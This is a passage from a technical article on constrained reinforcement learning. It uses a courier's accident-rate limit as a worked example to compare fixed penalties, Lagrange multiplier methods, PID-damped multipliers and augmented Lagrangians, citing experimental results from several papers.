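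The argument also holds only for linear penalties. Under a quadratic or exact penalty on average cost, the penalty added by one more risky action depends on how many risks the policy takes elsewhere, so a fixed reward per step cannot replace it. The courier's best policy is then a random mixture, as it was under the limit. When the policy is a neural network, neither the penalised nor the constrained objective is a simple function of θ. Results about small models with known probabilities are then weak evidence of which objective will train better, and penalties are attractive in practice mostly for other reasons.

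### Bad starts, impossible limits and existing code

Training usually starts with an untrained policy, which may be far over the limit. Suppose the courier starts at p = 0.5, with an accident rate of 0.055. At that point the quadratic penalty with k = 1,000 has a slope of −2.3 in p and the exact penalty with k = 10 has a slope of −0.5, so both push him back towards the limit. The barrier has no gradient there, because it would take the logarithm of a negative number. Gao and colleagues report that IPO, a method built on a logarithmic barrier, had trouble satisfying the limit in navigation tasks where the initial policies broke it.

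One remedy is to deal with the violation first. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, use a two-part procedure. The first part only reduces the cost, until the policy meets the limit, and the second optimises the objective with an exact penalty. A large penalty coefficient can make the first part unnecessary. With a small one, the second part may push the policy back over the limit, and the first then has to reduce the cost again. When they train policies, they set the coefficient to zero, so the updates alternate between raising reward and restoring feasibility.

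A penalised objective also has a maximum when no policy can meet the limit. If the transport authority set the limit on the accident rate at 0.005, the constrained problem would have no solution, since even slow riding has a rate of 0.01. The exact penalty with any k above 4.44 returns "always slow", the safest policy. The quadratic penalty does the same once k exceeds 444, but with k = 100 it returns a policy with a rate of 0.027. Getting a policy either way is convenient when nobody knows beforehand whether a limit is attainable. However, the violation is easy to overlook, because training ends normally and only a separate measurement of the accident rate reveals it.

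Penalties are also easy to program. A linear one needs a single change to existing training code, from r to r − λc. A penalty on the average cost also requires measuring the batch's average cost and computing the current weight from it. Petsagkourakis and colleagues use the REINFORCE algorithm and note that most policy optimisation methods could use the same penalty. Gaurav and colleagues chose penalties partly because they are simpler to implement than methods that adjust a Lagrange multiplier, which oscillated on their problem. Penalties can also take less computing time. On a simulated four-legged robot, Gao and colleagues found that Constrained Policy Optimization, a method that works with a large matrix at each update, took more than twice as long to train as their penalty method. These comparisons are for one training run, however, and a designer who has to try five coefficients before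 the cost comes out right has to train five times.

### What large coefficients cost

The quadratic solution is close to the limit only if k is large, but a large k makes the objective much steeper above the limit than below it. With k = 1,000, the courier's slope is −10.4 at p = 1 and 0.4 below the limit. Steps must be small enough that an update from the steep side doesn't far overshoot the maximum, and steps that small make progress slow on the gentle side.

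The courier's quadratic penalty has a curvature of 0.0162k, and a standard safe step size is 1 divided by the curvature. Suppose he starts at "always slow", updates p directly and knows the gradient exactly. He reaches the limit in 2 steps with k = 100, in 14 with k = 1,000 and in 135 with k = 10,000. Each tenfold increase in k cuts the final violation by a factor of ten and, from k = 1,000 onwards, also multiplies the number of steps by about ten.

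The exact penalty works with a smaller coefficient, but the slope changes abruptly at the limit. With k = 10 and a step size of 0.1, each update raises p by 0.04 when the courier is below the limit and lowers it by 0.05 when he is above it, so p keeps crossing 1/3 until the steps shrink. With k = 1,000, a single update from just above the limit would send p to 0.

*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) gives convergence rates for a broad class of problems with exact gradients. When the objective and the constraint are smooth, the number of gradient evaluations needed for an error of ε grows as 1/ε without a constraint and as 1/ε² with a quadratic penalty. When they are not smooth, the number grows as 1/ε³ without a constraint. The exact penalty keeps that rate, while the quadratic penalty needs 1/ε⁶. Smoothing out the exact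 penalty's corner is therefore worthwhile only if the rest of the problem is smooth.

Sampling noise makes the problems with large coefficients even worse. The update multiplies any error in the estimated cost gradient by the current weight. With a curved penalty, the weight is also estimated from the same noisy batch, which biases the update.

### Changing the penalty's shape with distance

Gao and colleagues look for a way around the trade-off by using different penalties at different distances from the limit. Their method, Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization (EPO), subtracts

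(1/μ)·[αv + (1 − α)v²]

where v is the violation, rescaled using the current batch of data, and μ is a factor that shrinks during training. For violations up to 1/2 they set α = 1, which makes the penalty linear. Above 1 they set α = 0, which makes it quadratic, and in between they use an equal mixture. The reason is simple calculus. The slope of v² is 2v, which is less than the slope of v for violations below 1/2, and v² itself is larger than v only above 1. The rule thus gives a firm push near the limit, where a quadratic would be too weak to bring the policy back, and a stronger push far away, where a linear penalty would act slowly. Two additional critics, one for each part, estimate the penalties from individual states.

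In the version they run, Gao and colleagues also smooth the corner by replacing [v]₊ with log(1 + eᵛ). This keeps the gradient well defined at the limit, which is often where the best policy lies. However, the smoothed function is still positive when v is zero or slightly negative, so it still puts some pressure on a policy that already meets the limit to reduce its cost, and the exact penalty's guarantee no longer applies as stated. The coefficient in this version also grows with the violation, by a factor of eᵛ that the gradient calculation treats as a constant.

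EPO was tested on four navigation tasks and four simulated running robots, with a cost limit of 25 and three random seeds per task. On the navigation tasks, it brought the cost under the limit faster than the other methods. P3O, which uses a plain exact penalty, was slow to reduce the cost when the first policy was far over the limit, which is consistent with the argument for adding a quadratic part. In an ablation on one navigation task, mixing the linear and quadratic penalties worked better than using either alone, and rounding the penalty's corner made training more stable. Results on the running robots were more mixed. A version of PPO with an adjustable multiplier earned more reward than EPO on two of the four, though its cost swung widely around the limit. With only three seeds per task, small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

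### The Policy Gradient Penalty method

EPO's theory assumes that training finds the best policy for each value of μ, which no sampling method can guarantee for a neural network. Wolf and colleagues prove a result about the policy that training actually produces. They study exploration without a task reward, where the policy should spread its time as evenly as possible over all states and actions while respecting a limit. Their objective is the entropy of the *occupancy measure*, the discounted share of time m(s, a) that a policy spends taking action a in state s. Entropy is highest when all the shares are equal. Expected return and expected cost are weighted sums of the same shares.

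The Policy Gradient Penalty method (PGP) adds a quadratic penalty with a fixed coefficient k. One update works as follows:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of rollouts.
2. Estimate the share of time for each state and action by counting visits.
3. Give each pair a *pseudo-reward*, the amount by which the penalised objective would rise if the pair's share grew slightly.
4. Apply the REINFORCE estimator to the same rollouts, with the pseudo-rewards in place of rewards, and take a step.

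For a limit on expected cost the pseudo-reward is

−log m(s, a) − 1 − 2k·[J_C − d]₊·c(s, a)

where m and J_C are the batch estimates. Rarely visited pairs earn more, which drives exploration. Costly pairs lose in proportion to the current violation, and once the policy is within the limit the last term vanishes. This is the changing weight from the chain rule again, with entropy in place of reward. One batch serves for both the shares and the gradient, so the estimate is biased, but Wolf and colleagues show that this part of the bias shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the batch size.

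Their guarantee applies to the *last iterate*, the final policy of training. Its expected entropy is within ε of the best achievable under the limit, and its expected violation is at most ε. The earlier policy-gradient guarantee for this problem, from a method by Ying and colleagues, is weaker because it holds only for the average over all policies met during training. If a courier alternates between p = 0 and p = 2/3, his average accident rate is exactly 0.04, but if training stops at p = 2/3, the deployed policy has a rate of 0.07. Averaging the two networks' weights would not help either, because the averaged network need not behave like a mixture of the two.

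PGP needs about 1/ε⁶ rollouts to bring both the error on the penalised objective and the constraint violation down to ε. If k is the steepness of the penalty, the number of updates grows as k/ε and the batch size as k²/ε², so the total number of rollouts grows as k³/ε³. Keeping the violation below ε requires k to grow as 1/ε, which accounts for half of the exponent. Halving ε therefore takes four times as many updates with sixteen times as many rollouts each, or 64 times as many rollouts in total, although each rollout gets only slightly longer.

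The theorem also requires finitely many states and actions, and a small change in the occupancy measure must correspond to a small change in θ. The paper verifies this second condition for policies with a separate bounded parameter for each state and action when every state can occur as a starting state. A feasible policy must exist, and the limit must have a finite Lagrange multiplier that closes the gap between the constrained problem and its weighted version, a property called strong duality. Requiring strong duality is weaker than the more common requirement of a policy that stays strictly within the limit, and for a limit on expected cost a single feasible policy is enough. The theorem guarantees relaxed feasibility on average over the randomness of training.

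Wolf and colleagues compared PGP with Ying's method, a primal-dual algorithm that raises the weight on the cost while the policy is over the limit and lowers it when the policy is under. They used ten random seeds for a grid world with dangerous holes and five for a cart-pole task, in which a cart has to swing up a pole without leaving a stretch of track. They checked the policies saved in the last 1,000 epochs of training in the grid world and the last 500 in the cart-pole task, and counted how many exceeded the limit by no more than a given tolerance.

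| Task and tolerance | PGP | Primal-dual |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world, 0.1 | 97% | 65% |
| Grid world, 0.01 | 92% | 51% |
| Cart-pole, 0.1 | 97% | 70% |
| Cart-pole, 0.01 | 94% | 53% |

The primal-dual policies kept crossing back and forth over the limit, so whether the last one was acceptable depended on when training stopped. PGP was steadier without being overly cautious. In the cart-pole task, 86 per cent of its late policies kept the pole up for more than 60 steps, against 42 per cent for the baseline. In the grid world, at least, the baseline was tuned with a search over seven values for each of its two step sizes and for a momentum term. However, it is only one primal-dual algorithm, and others are designed specifically to damp such oscillations.

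The tolerances loosen the constraint more than their size suggests. In the grid world, a hole has a cost of 50 and every other square has a cost of −0.001. The expected cost must not exceed zero, so a policy may spend at most about 0.002 per cent of its time in holes. A tolerance of 0.1 permits about 0.2 per cent, a hundred times that limit, and a tolerance of 0.01 permits about eleven times the limit.

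In practice, the coefficient k caused less trouble than the theory suggests. In the grid world, final entropy hardly changed across several orders of magnitude of k once k was large enough to enforce the limit. Training did take longer, increasing from about 2,200 epochs at k = 0.005 to 5,000 at k = 1 and 10,000 at k = 100. A 20,000-fold increase in k thus lengthened training less than fivefold, whereas the bound on the number of updates grows in proportion to k when k is large. Batches of eight rollouts were also enough, although the theory requires a batch size that grows as 1/ε⁴.

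Coefficients as small as 0.005 worked because each hole had a cost of 50. When Wolf and colleagues cut that cost to 2, they needed larger coefficients for similar results. The units of cost also matter. If the courier's employer counted accidents per hundred deliveries, every violation would be a hundred times larger and its square 10,000 times larger, so a coefficient of 0.1 would have the same effect as 1,000 does with the original units. A value of k that suits one task is therefore a poor guide to the value another task needs, even when the penalty has the same form.

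## When a fixed penalty gives the wrong policy

No fixed linear penalty makes p = 1/3, the courier's best policy within his limit, the unique optimum. The best policy under the penalty is always to ride fast if λ is below 4.44 and always to ride slowly if it is above 4.44.

Sampling noise can hide the problem. At λ = 4.4 and p = 1/3, the true gradient in θ is 0.0009, but an estimate from one delivery has a standard deviation of about 0.52, even with a good baseline. Reducing the standard error to the size of the gradient takes roughly 345,000 deliveries. In a shorter run, p mostly drifts at random. If p is near 1/3 when training stops, the weight looks well chosen, but a second run with the same weight may end somewhere else.

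*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) and *ReLOAD* (2023) both use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the mistaken belief that ordinary reinforcement learning is enough once the right weight is known. The belief is wrong when the best policy within the limit has to randomise, as the courier's does. *ReLOAD* notes an exception for limits near the extremes of what any policy can achieve. If the courier's limit were 0.01, every λ above 4.44 would give the right policy.

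### The right multiplier and the wrong policy

The failure is easier to understand if we plot each policy as a point, with its expected cost on the horizontal axis and its value on the vertical axis. The courier's two deterministic policies are at (0.01, 0.6) and (0.10, 1), and his random policies fill the straight line between them. In a larger problem, the policies fill a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The system could reach the midpoint of such a line by tossing a coin before each run to choose between the policies at its ends.

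A memoryless policy can do equally well. One such policy chooses each action in a state in proportion to the share of time the two policies spend on that state-action pair, averaged across the two. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves that this policy reproduces the averaged shares exactly, and therefore the averaged reward and cost.

Policies with the same penalised value J_R − λJ_C lie on a straight line of slope λ. Maximising this value means sliding the line upwards until it last touches the region, either at a corner or, if λ equals the slope of an edge, along that whole edge. When states and actions are finite, the corners are deterministic policies. The limit on J_C usually crosses the upper boundary partway along an edge, at a point that is not the unique maximiser for any λ.

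A fixed penalty weight can lose reward, as in the case of the courier with three customers, who may add at most 0.10 of accident risk per day. His upper boundary has corners at extra risks of 0, 0.06 and 0.16, with extra rewards of 0, 0.66 and 1.66. The best random policy within the limit earns 1.06. With a fixed weight, the optimal policy is at the first corner if the weight is above 11, the second if it is between 10 and 11, and the third if it is below 10. The third corner breaks the limit, so the most he can earn within the limit using a fixed weight is 0.66.

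The loss is often smaller in larger problems. Under a single limit, the best policy needs to randomise in only one state, so if a hundred customers offered different ratios of reward to risk, a well-chosen weight would give the right decision for at least 99 of them. The loss is large when one random choice matters a lot, such as which of two routes to take at the start, or when many decisions offer the same ratio and so all switch together as the weight changes.

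The weight of 4.44 can still be used to find the best value achievable under the limit. The *Lagrangian* is J_R − λ(J_C − d), the penalised objective with the constant λd added. For a given λ, let D(λ) be its maximum over all policies. A policy within the limit has a Lagrangian at least as large as its value, so D(λ) is never below the best value achievable under the limit. For the courier, D(λ) is the larger of 1 − 0.06λ (always fast) and 0.6 + 0.03λ (always slow). These are equal at λ = 4.44, where D(λ) reaches its minimum of 0.733. This minimum equals the value of the best policy within the limit.

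The difference between the minimum of D and the best constrained value is the *duality gap*. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that this gap is zero whenever rewards are bounded and some policy stays strictly within every limit (Slater's condition). The proof uses the convex region. Because policies can be mixed, loosening a limit brings constant or diminishing gains in value, which is enough to make the gap zero. The result is not obvious, because neither value nor cost is a simple function of the policy's action probabilities.

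A zero gap guarantees that the multiplier gives the right value, but it doesn't guarantee the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by the same four researchers, makes this point. The best constrained policies always maximise the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier, but other policies may maximise it too, including some that break the limit, and in the courier example every policy maximises it.

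*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy breaks even on average against an opponent who chooses uniformly at random, but only uniform play is guaranteed to do so if the opponent adapts. Similarly, p = 1/3 is the courier's only policy whose cost equals the limit, so it is the only one whose Lagrangian stays the same when λ changes.

The zero-gap theorem also assumes a single environment, known or unknown. The recipe for mixing two policies uses their shares of time, which depend on the transition probabilities, so one memoryless policy may not reproduce the mixture in several environments. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a range of possible transition probabilities in which the gap is positive and closes only when the range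 shrinks to a single value. The theorem therefore may not hold for a courier who must meet his limit on both dry and wet roads.

### Stretches of the frontier that no weight can reach

The upper boundary of the region is the *frontier*, the set of best available trade-offs. If training can choose only from a restricted class of policies, the frontier may curve inwards, and then the correct policy does not even tie for the best penalised score. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, illustrate this with the problem of minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, where x lies between 0 and π/2.

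Since cos x falls and sin x rises over this range, the solution is the largest x that the limit allows, arcsin ε. With ε = 0.6, the objective there is 0.8 and the Lagrange multiplier is 0.75. The penalised version minimises cos x + c·sin x. This function is concave over the range, so its minimum is at one of the ends. If c is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x = 1. If c is above 1, it is at x = 0, where sin x = 0 but the objective has its worst value, 1.

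Setting c to the correct multiplier, 0.75, does not help. The penalised objective is then 0.75 at x = π/2, 1 at x = 0 and 1.25 at the constrained solution. This solution is the maximum of the penalised objective, so gradient descent that starts near it moves away.

Randomising would also help here. Choosing x = π/2 with probability 0.6 and x = 0 otherwise gives an expected cost of 0.6 and an expected objective of 0.4, half that of the best single x. The duality gap is also 0.4, so in this example it equals the increase in the objective from having to use a single x.

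Ramirez and colleagues adapted an example from Degrave and Korshunova's *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?* (2021), which minimises a weighted sum of two losses using the same optimiser but two different models. With one model, changing the weight moved the solution smoothly along the frontier. With the other, every run ended near one of two extremes, and changing the weight only affected how many starting points led to each. They add that most real frontiers mix both shapes, so a slight change in the weight can make the solution jump. Mapping the frontier in advance to check for this would be harder than solving the original problem.

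How much of this applies depends on what the policy can represent. A large enough network that assigns a probability to each of a few actions can approximate any mixture. Robot policies more often output the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a single Gaussian over actions. If such a policy passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, it will also sometimes steer straight at it.

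Paternain and colleagues give a bound on the loss that is proportional to 1/(1 − γ) and to the network's error, in the worst state, when imitating an arbitrary policy. They acknowledge that this error is not guaranteed to be small for the usual networks. In their grid-world test, a simulated agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99 per cent probability. When they made the policy treat larger blocks of squares as one state, the duality gap grew, and with the largest blocks the agent could not learn a successful policy.

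Researchers who train with several rewards also know this restriction. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) includes a baseline that sweeps the weight on ethical violations from 0.1 to 10, and notes that the sweep can find only points on the outer, convex edge of the achievable trade-offs. A second baseline adjusts its weight during training, and its sweep covers budgets of 0.5 to 4 violations per episode. The second sweep is easier to interpret because each setting is in the units a regulator or customer would use.

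### Giving the policy the multiplier as an input

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show this failure in an ordinary task. A robot monitors two places, R₁ and R₂, from a base, R₀. From the base it must move to one of the two places, and from there it can stay or return. It must spend at least a third of its time in each place and otherwise be at the base as much as possible. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the problem, because the robot then spends a third of its time at each of the three locations.

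A weighted reward gives 1 per step at the base, λ₁ at R₁ and λ₂ at R₂. If both weights are below 1, the robot returns to base as often as it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for R₁ and R₂. If the larger weight is above 1, the optimal policy is to go to the place with that weight and stay there. If both weights equal 1, every step gives the same reward, so every policy is optimal.

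One remedy is to give the policy the current multipliers as an extra input. During training, the policy learns what to do for many different multiplier values, which is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. During deployment, the system keeps updating the multipliers. Each one rises while the policy is short of the corresponding requirement and drops while the policy exceeds it, so its value records the shortfall so far.

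The courier rides fast when λ is below 4.44 and slowly when it is above. After each delivery, λ rises by 0.96η if there was an accident and falls by 0.04η if there was none, where η is a step size. On average, a fast delivery raises λ by 0.06η and a slow one lowers it by 0.03η. Near 4.44, these changes balance when he makes one fast delivery for every two slow ones, which gives an accident rate of 0.04.

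Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run average meets every requirement with probability one, provided that some policy meets them all by a margin and the measured rewards are unbiased. The average reward falls short of the best possible by at most ηB²/2, where B is the most that one step's reward or cost can differ from its target.

The guarantee does not cover the early period. If the courier starts at λ = 0 with η = 0.5, he rides fast for about 148 deliveries before λ reaches 4.44, and has about 15 accidents where the limit allows six. A smaller η tightens the bound on lost reward but lengthens this phase. Starting λ near 4.44 avoids it, if someone has already estimated that value. The method also requires measuring the constrained quantity during use, which is easy for accidents but may be impossible if only a simulator can measure the quantity.

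In a larger test, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues used a policy gradient to train a simulated robot that had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions. All 100 test runs, each of 200,000 steps, met all four requirements. Because there was no other reward to maximise, the test shows that the method can satisfy requirements but gives little evidence of how much reward it gives up to do so.

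Another option is to average the policies from all the multiplier updates by drawing one of them at random. This would meet the requirements in the long run, but it means storing every network, and nobody has a good general way to compress the collection into one.

### The case for constraints over fixed penalties

Ramirez and colleagues argue that fixed weighted sums are the wrong default whenever a requirement must be met. They leave out penalties on the size of a violation, such as the quadratic and exact penalties that bring the courier close to p = 1/3. The cos x example supports their first point, that the penalised and constrained problems can have different solutions. Their other two points apply even when a suitable weight exists.

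The second is the computation needed to find that weight. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits while keeping at most 50 per cent of its connections active, with a tolerance of one percentage point. Two runs bracketed the target, and five steps of bisection, which repeatedly halves the remaining interval, closed in on it.

| Training run | Penalty coefficient | Connections active |
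|---|---|---|
| First bracket | 0.001 | 84.5% |
| Second bracket | 1 | 25.3% |
| Bisection 1 | 0.032 | 68.1% |
| Bisection 2 | 0.178 | 54.2% |
| Bisection 3 | 0.422 | 39.0% |
| Bisection 4 | 0.274 | 46.9% |
| Bisection 5 | 0.221 | 50.5% |

Each row is a complete training run. A method that adjusts the weight during training can reach the target in one run and takes little extra time. Its median running time was 1.6 per cent longer than that of a penalised run on this task (8.30 minutes against 8.17) and 5.2 per cent longer on a small classification task (5.68 seconds against 5.40). Seven penalised runs at 8.17 minutes each take 57 minutes. The experiment is less informative about lost performance, because training accuracy was at least 99.96 per cent in every run, including the one that removed three quarters of the connections.

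In the classification task, the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70 per cent. Ramirez and colleagues tried the same 20 numbers as penalty coefficients and as step sizes for an adjustable weight. None of the coefficients came within a percentage point of the target, while 15 of the step sizes did, with 84 per cent accuracy. The closest coefficient, 2.15, gave a probability of 75 per cent and 74 per cent accuracy. They acknowledge that a finer grid might well have included a coefficient that worked, and the adjustable weight did settle at 1.83, between two of the values they tried. The comparison is therefore good evidence that step sizes are easier to tune, but it does little to show that no fixed coefficient would work.

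Their third point is that a stated limit makes people accountable, because it is either met or broken and anyone who relaxes it has to change a visible number. A penalty coefficient doesn't state a limit, so lowering it can pass for routine tuning. The courier's employer could cut λ from 4.5 to 4.4, a change of about 2 per cent, and raise the accident rate tenfold. But an organisation could also train with a penalty, publish the limit separately and test the finished policy against it. In either case, the published limit and the test protect the requirement, and a constrained formulation makes both harder to forget.

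Ramirez and colleagues answer five objections to using constraints instead of penalties. They concede the first, that a penalty is sometimes the better description of the problem. To the objection that penalties are more practical, they reply that an adjustable weight needs nearly the same training code. Another objection is that moderate tuning usually gives acceptable results, but an acceptable trade-off can still violate a requirement. A model that meets its limit on training data may also exceed it on new data, but they point out that penalties offer no better protection against this.

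The remaining objection is that constrained problems can be hard to solve. Limits estimated from small batches are noisy, and training may oscillate or diverge. The simplest multiplier updates fail even on the cos x problem, and Ramirez and colleagues had to damp them to reach the solution. They reply that this is a reason to improve constrained methods, since a penalised problem is just as noisy and only shifts the difficulty to choosing the coefficient. That is persuasive for someone choosing what to work on over several years, but a designer who has to deploy a system next month may reasonably prefer seven stable penalised runs to one constrained run that oscillates.

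Their rule for choosing between a constraint and a penalty depends on what the quantity means. A quantity that must stay on one side of a meaningful threshold, whatever the effect on performance, is a requirement and should be a constraint. Something to discourage or trade off, or a proxy with no clear threshold, is a preference and suits a penalty. The transport authority's limit of four accidents per hundred deliveries is a requirement. A courier company that would simply like fewer accidents has a preference, and a numerical limit would impose a sharp boundary that doesn't reflect what the company wants.

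### From supervised learning to policy gradients

All of these experiments use supervised learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. The argument about different solutions also applies fully to decision problems, as the courier and monitoring robot examples show. The argument about accountability does not depend on the training method.

Tuning probably takes at least as much computation with policy gradients. Two runs with the same coefficient can produce policies with different costs, so a bisection search may need several runs at each step to avoid continuing in the wrong half of the interval. Paternain and colleagues warn that even for experts, choosing the weights can be as hard as solving the reinforcement-learning problem itself, because no simple relation links a weight to the cost of the final policy.

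The overhead figures are harder to transfer to reinforcement learning. Collecting rollouts often takes most of the training time, and the same rollouts provide both reward and cost measurements, which would keep the overhead low. But a method that trains a second critic to predict cost would add more computation than the few arithmetic operations that Ramirez and colleagues timed.

Noise is the biggest difference. In the classification task they computed the constraint from all 400 data points at every step, and in the digit task the share of active connections follows from the network's parameters. Sampling error in the constraint therefore affected neither weight update, but it would affect the courier's. If his true accident rate is 0.05 and he measures it over 100 deliveries, he sees fewer than four accidents in about 26 per cent of batches, and the update then lowers the weight even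 though he is over the limit. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that such noise keeps multipliers fluctuating, and that the remedies add new settings to tune.

A fixed weight does not change during training, so it avoids this particular problem. The user still has to measure the finished policy's accident rate, and if that rate is 0.04, it takes about 1,500 deliveries to reduce the standard error to 0.005.

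## Penalties that adjust themselves: Lagrange multipliers

With a fixed penalty, the designer has to guess the exchange rate between reward and cost, which for the courier is 4.44. A *primal-dual method* searches for this rate during training. It treats the weight λ as a Lagrange multiplier, raising it while the policy is over the limit and lowering it while the policy is under. ("Primal" refers to the policy and "dual" to the multiplier.) One cycle has four steps:

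1. Run the current policy for a batch of rollouts.
2. Average the returns and costs to estimate J_R and J_C, and estimate the gradient of each.
3. Move θ a small step along ∇J_R − λ∇J_C.
4. Replace λ with max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a step size.

λ must not fall below zero, because a negative value would reward accidents. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) divide the direction in step 3 by 1 + λ, since a large λ would otherwise cause a destabilising jump in the policy. They also train separate critics for reward and cost, because a single critic for r − λc would be out of date whenever λ changed.

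Suppose the courier starts at p = 0.5 with λ = 0 and knows the exact gradients and accident rates, so there is no sampling noise. He updates p directly with a step size of 1, then uses the new policy's accident rate to update λ with η = 50.

| Update | p | Accident rate | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.055 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 5.55 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.061 | 9.17 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.010 | 6.83 |
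| 8 | 0.00 | 0.010 | 3.83 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.030 | 2.08 |
| 12 | 0.61 | 0.065 | 3.78 |
| 14 | 0.59 | 0.063 | 6.44 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.028 | 6.20 |
| 18 | 0.00 | 0.010 | 3.40 |

From here on, p swings between 0 and about 0.67 and λ between about 2.1 and 6.8 without ever settling, and each cycle takes just under ten updates. If the courier updated λ from the old policy's accident rate instead, the swings would grow until p hit both 0 and 1.

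### Why the multiplier overshoots

As long as λ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all past violations. This sum grows while the accident rate is over 0.04, so λ peaks just as the rate comes back to the limit. At update 4 the courier is already slowing down, but λ is 9.17, more than twice the right value of 4.44. It can fall only while the accident rate is below the limit, so the courier rides too slowly for several updates before λ is back near 4.44. By then p is far too low, so λ keeps falling past 4.44 until the rate rises back to the limit.

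Engineers know this pattern from *integral control*, in which a controller responds to the accumulated error. Stooke and colleagues observed the typical quarter-cycle lag between cost and multiplier when they trained a simulated four-legged robot. With small steps, the courier's p follows the same equation as a weight on a spring. The acceleration of p is proportional to −(p − 1/3), so p is always pulled towards 1/3 and always overshoots it.

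Friction brings a real spring to rest. In constrained optimisation, the curvature of the Lagrangian can damp the swings in a similar way, according to a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr that Stooke and colleagues extend. The courier's reward and accident rate are both linear in p, so his Lagrangian has no curvature to damp the swings.

Changing η alone is a poor remedy for the oscillations. As Stooke and colleagues raised η on one robot task, the oscillations became shorter and smaller and eventually disappeared, but the return also fell. With a large η, λ jumped between extremes from one update to the next, so for much of training the policy was optimised only to increase reward or only to reduce cost.

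The momentum in many standard optimisers makes the overshoot in λ worse. *On PI controllers for updating Lagrange multipliers in constrained optimization* (Gallego-Posada, 2024) explains that positive momentum can keep pushing λ up strongly even as the policy approaches feasibility. One way to limit the overshoot is to reset λ to zero as soon as the policy meets the limit. This removes the accumulated excess, but it requires certainty that the policy is within the limit, which a noisy batch cannot provide.

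### Adding friction

Stooke and colleagues add two terms to the multiplier, taken from the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers common in industry:

λ = [K_P·(J_C − d) + K_I·(sum of past violations) + K_D·(latest rise in cost)]₊

The *proportional* term responds to the current violation and vanishes when the cost is back at the limit. It damps the oscillation as friction damps a spring. With K_P = K_I = 50 and the same start as before, the courier's p is 0.84 after two updates, 0.35 after four, 0.16 after six, 0.29 after eight and 0.33 after 18. Near the solution, each update shrinks the swings by about 23 per cent. Gallego-Posada shows that, with equal gains, this method is the same as the *optimistic gradient method*, a known remedy for cycling in two-player games.

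The integral term is still necessary because at p = 1/3 there is no violation, so the proportional term is zero and only the accumulated sum can keep λ at 4.44. A proportional term alone would act like the quadratic penalty, which affects the policy only when the constraint is violated.

The *derivative* term counts only increases in cost, so it can raise λ before the policy exceeds the limit, and it does not slow the policy's return once it has exceeded the limit. In Stooke and colleagues' runs, it removed the initial overshoot. It also amplifies noise, because the difference between two noisy estimates is noisier than either. The researchers therefore smooth the measurements first.

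The evidence that these terms help is mixed. In four robot tasks, Stooke and colleagues found that the proportional term reduced total violations during training over a wide range of K_I, though not at the highest values, where the integral term dominated. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and ordinary multipliers on its tasks, even after considerable tuning. With a simulated car, the PID version had a lower mean cost (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th percentile (83 against 64). Damping can only help where oscillation causes the violations.

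The gains also depend on the units of reward. If the courier's employer counted rewards in units a tenth as large, the right multiplier would be 44.4, and every gain would have to be ten times larger to produce the same behaviour. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. In their tests, training then looked nearly identical whether they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

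### Tightening the limit gradually

Part of the overshoot comes from the start of training, when an untrained policy may be far over the limit and a large sum builds up. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed limit with one that starts at the policy's current cost and moves smoothly down to d. For a courier with a steady accident rate of 0.10, a moderate setting would put the moving limit at 0.084 after two updates, 0.052 after six and 0.042 after ten. The multiplier then responds only to the gap between his accident rate and the moving limit, so it builds up less excess.

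The method's name stands for active disturbance rejection control. Its second component, an *observer*, estimates how everything other than the multiplier, such as reward learning, changes the cost, and adds a correction to λ. Substituting the observer into the update simplifies it to a PID rule applied to the distance from the moving limit, plus a small term for the limit's acceleration. In practice, the method therefore differs from ordinary PID in its moving limit and in how the gains are set.

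Zhang and colleagues derive a minimum observer gain that guarantees stability, which should reduce trial and error. The minimum depends on bounds on how fast the disturbance can change, which a designer has to assume or estimate for a neural network. They report up to 74 per cent fewer violations than earlier methods. The moving limit is best suited to simulators, because it is designed to allow extra accidents early in training.

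### Combining a multiplier with a quadratic penalty

The quadratic penalty from earlier stops the courier at an accident rate of 0.062 when k = 100. The *augmented Lagrangian* keeps the penalty at this strength and removes the remaining violation with a multiplier. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, apply this classic technique to policy gradients. Written for costs, their objective is

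J_R − (β/2)·[J_C − d + λ/β]₊² + λ²/(2β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Its gradient gives the cost a weight of [λ + β(J_C − d)]₊, which is the multiplier plus a proportional term, as in the PID rule. The difference is in the schedule. The augmented Lagrangian holds λ fixed until the policy is close to the best one for this objective, and only then updates λ.

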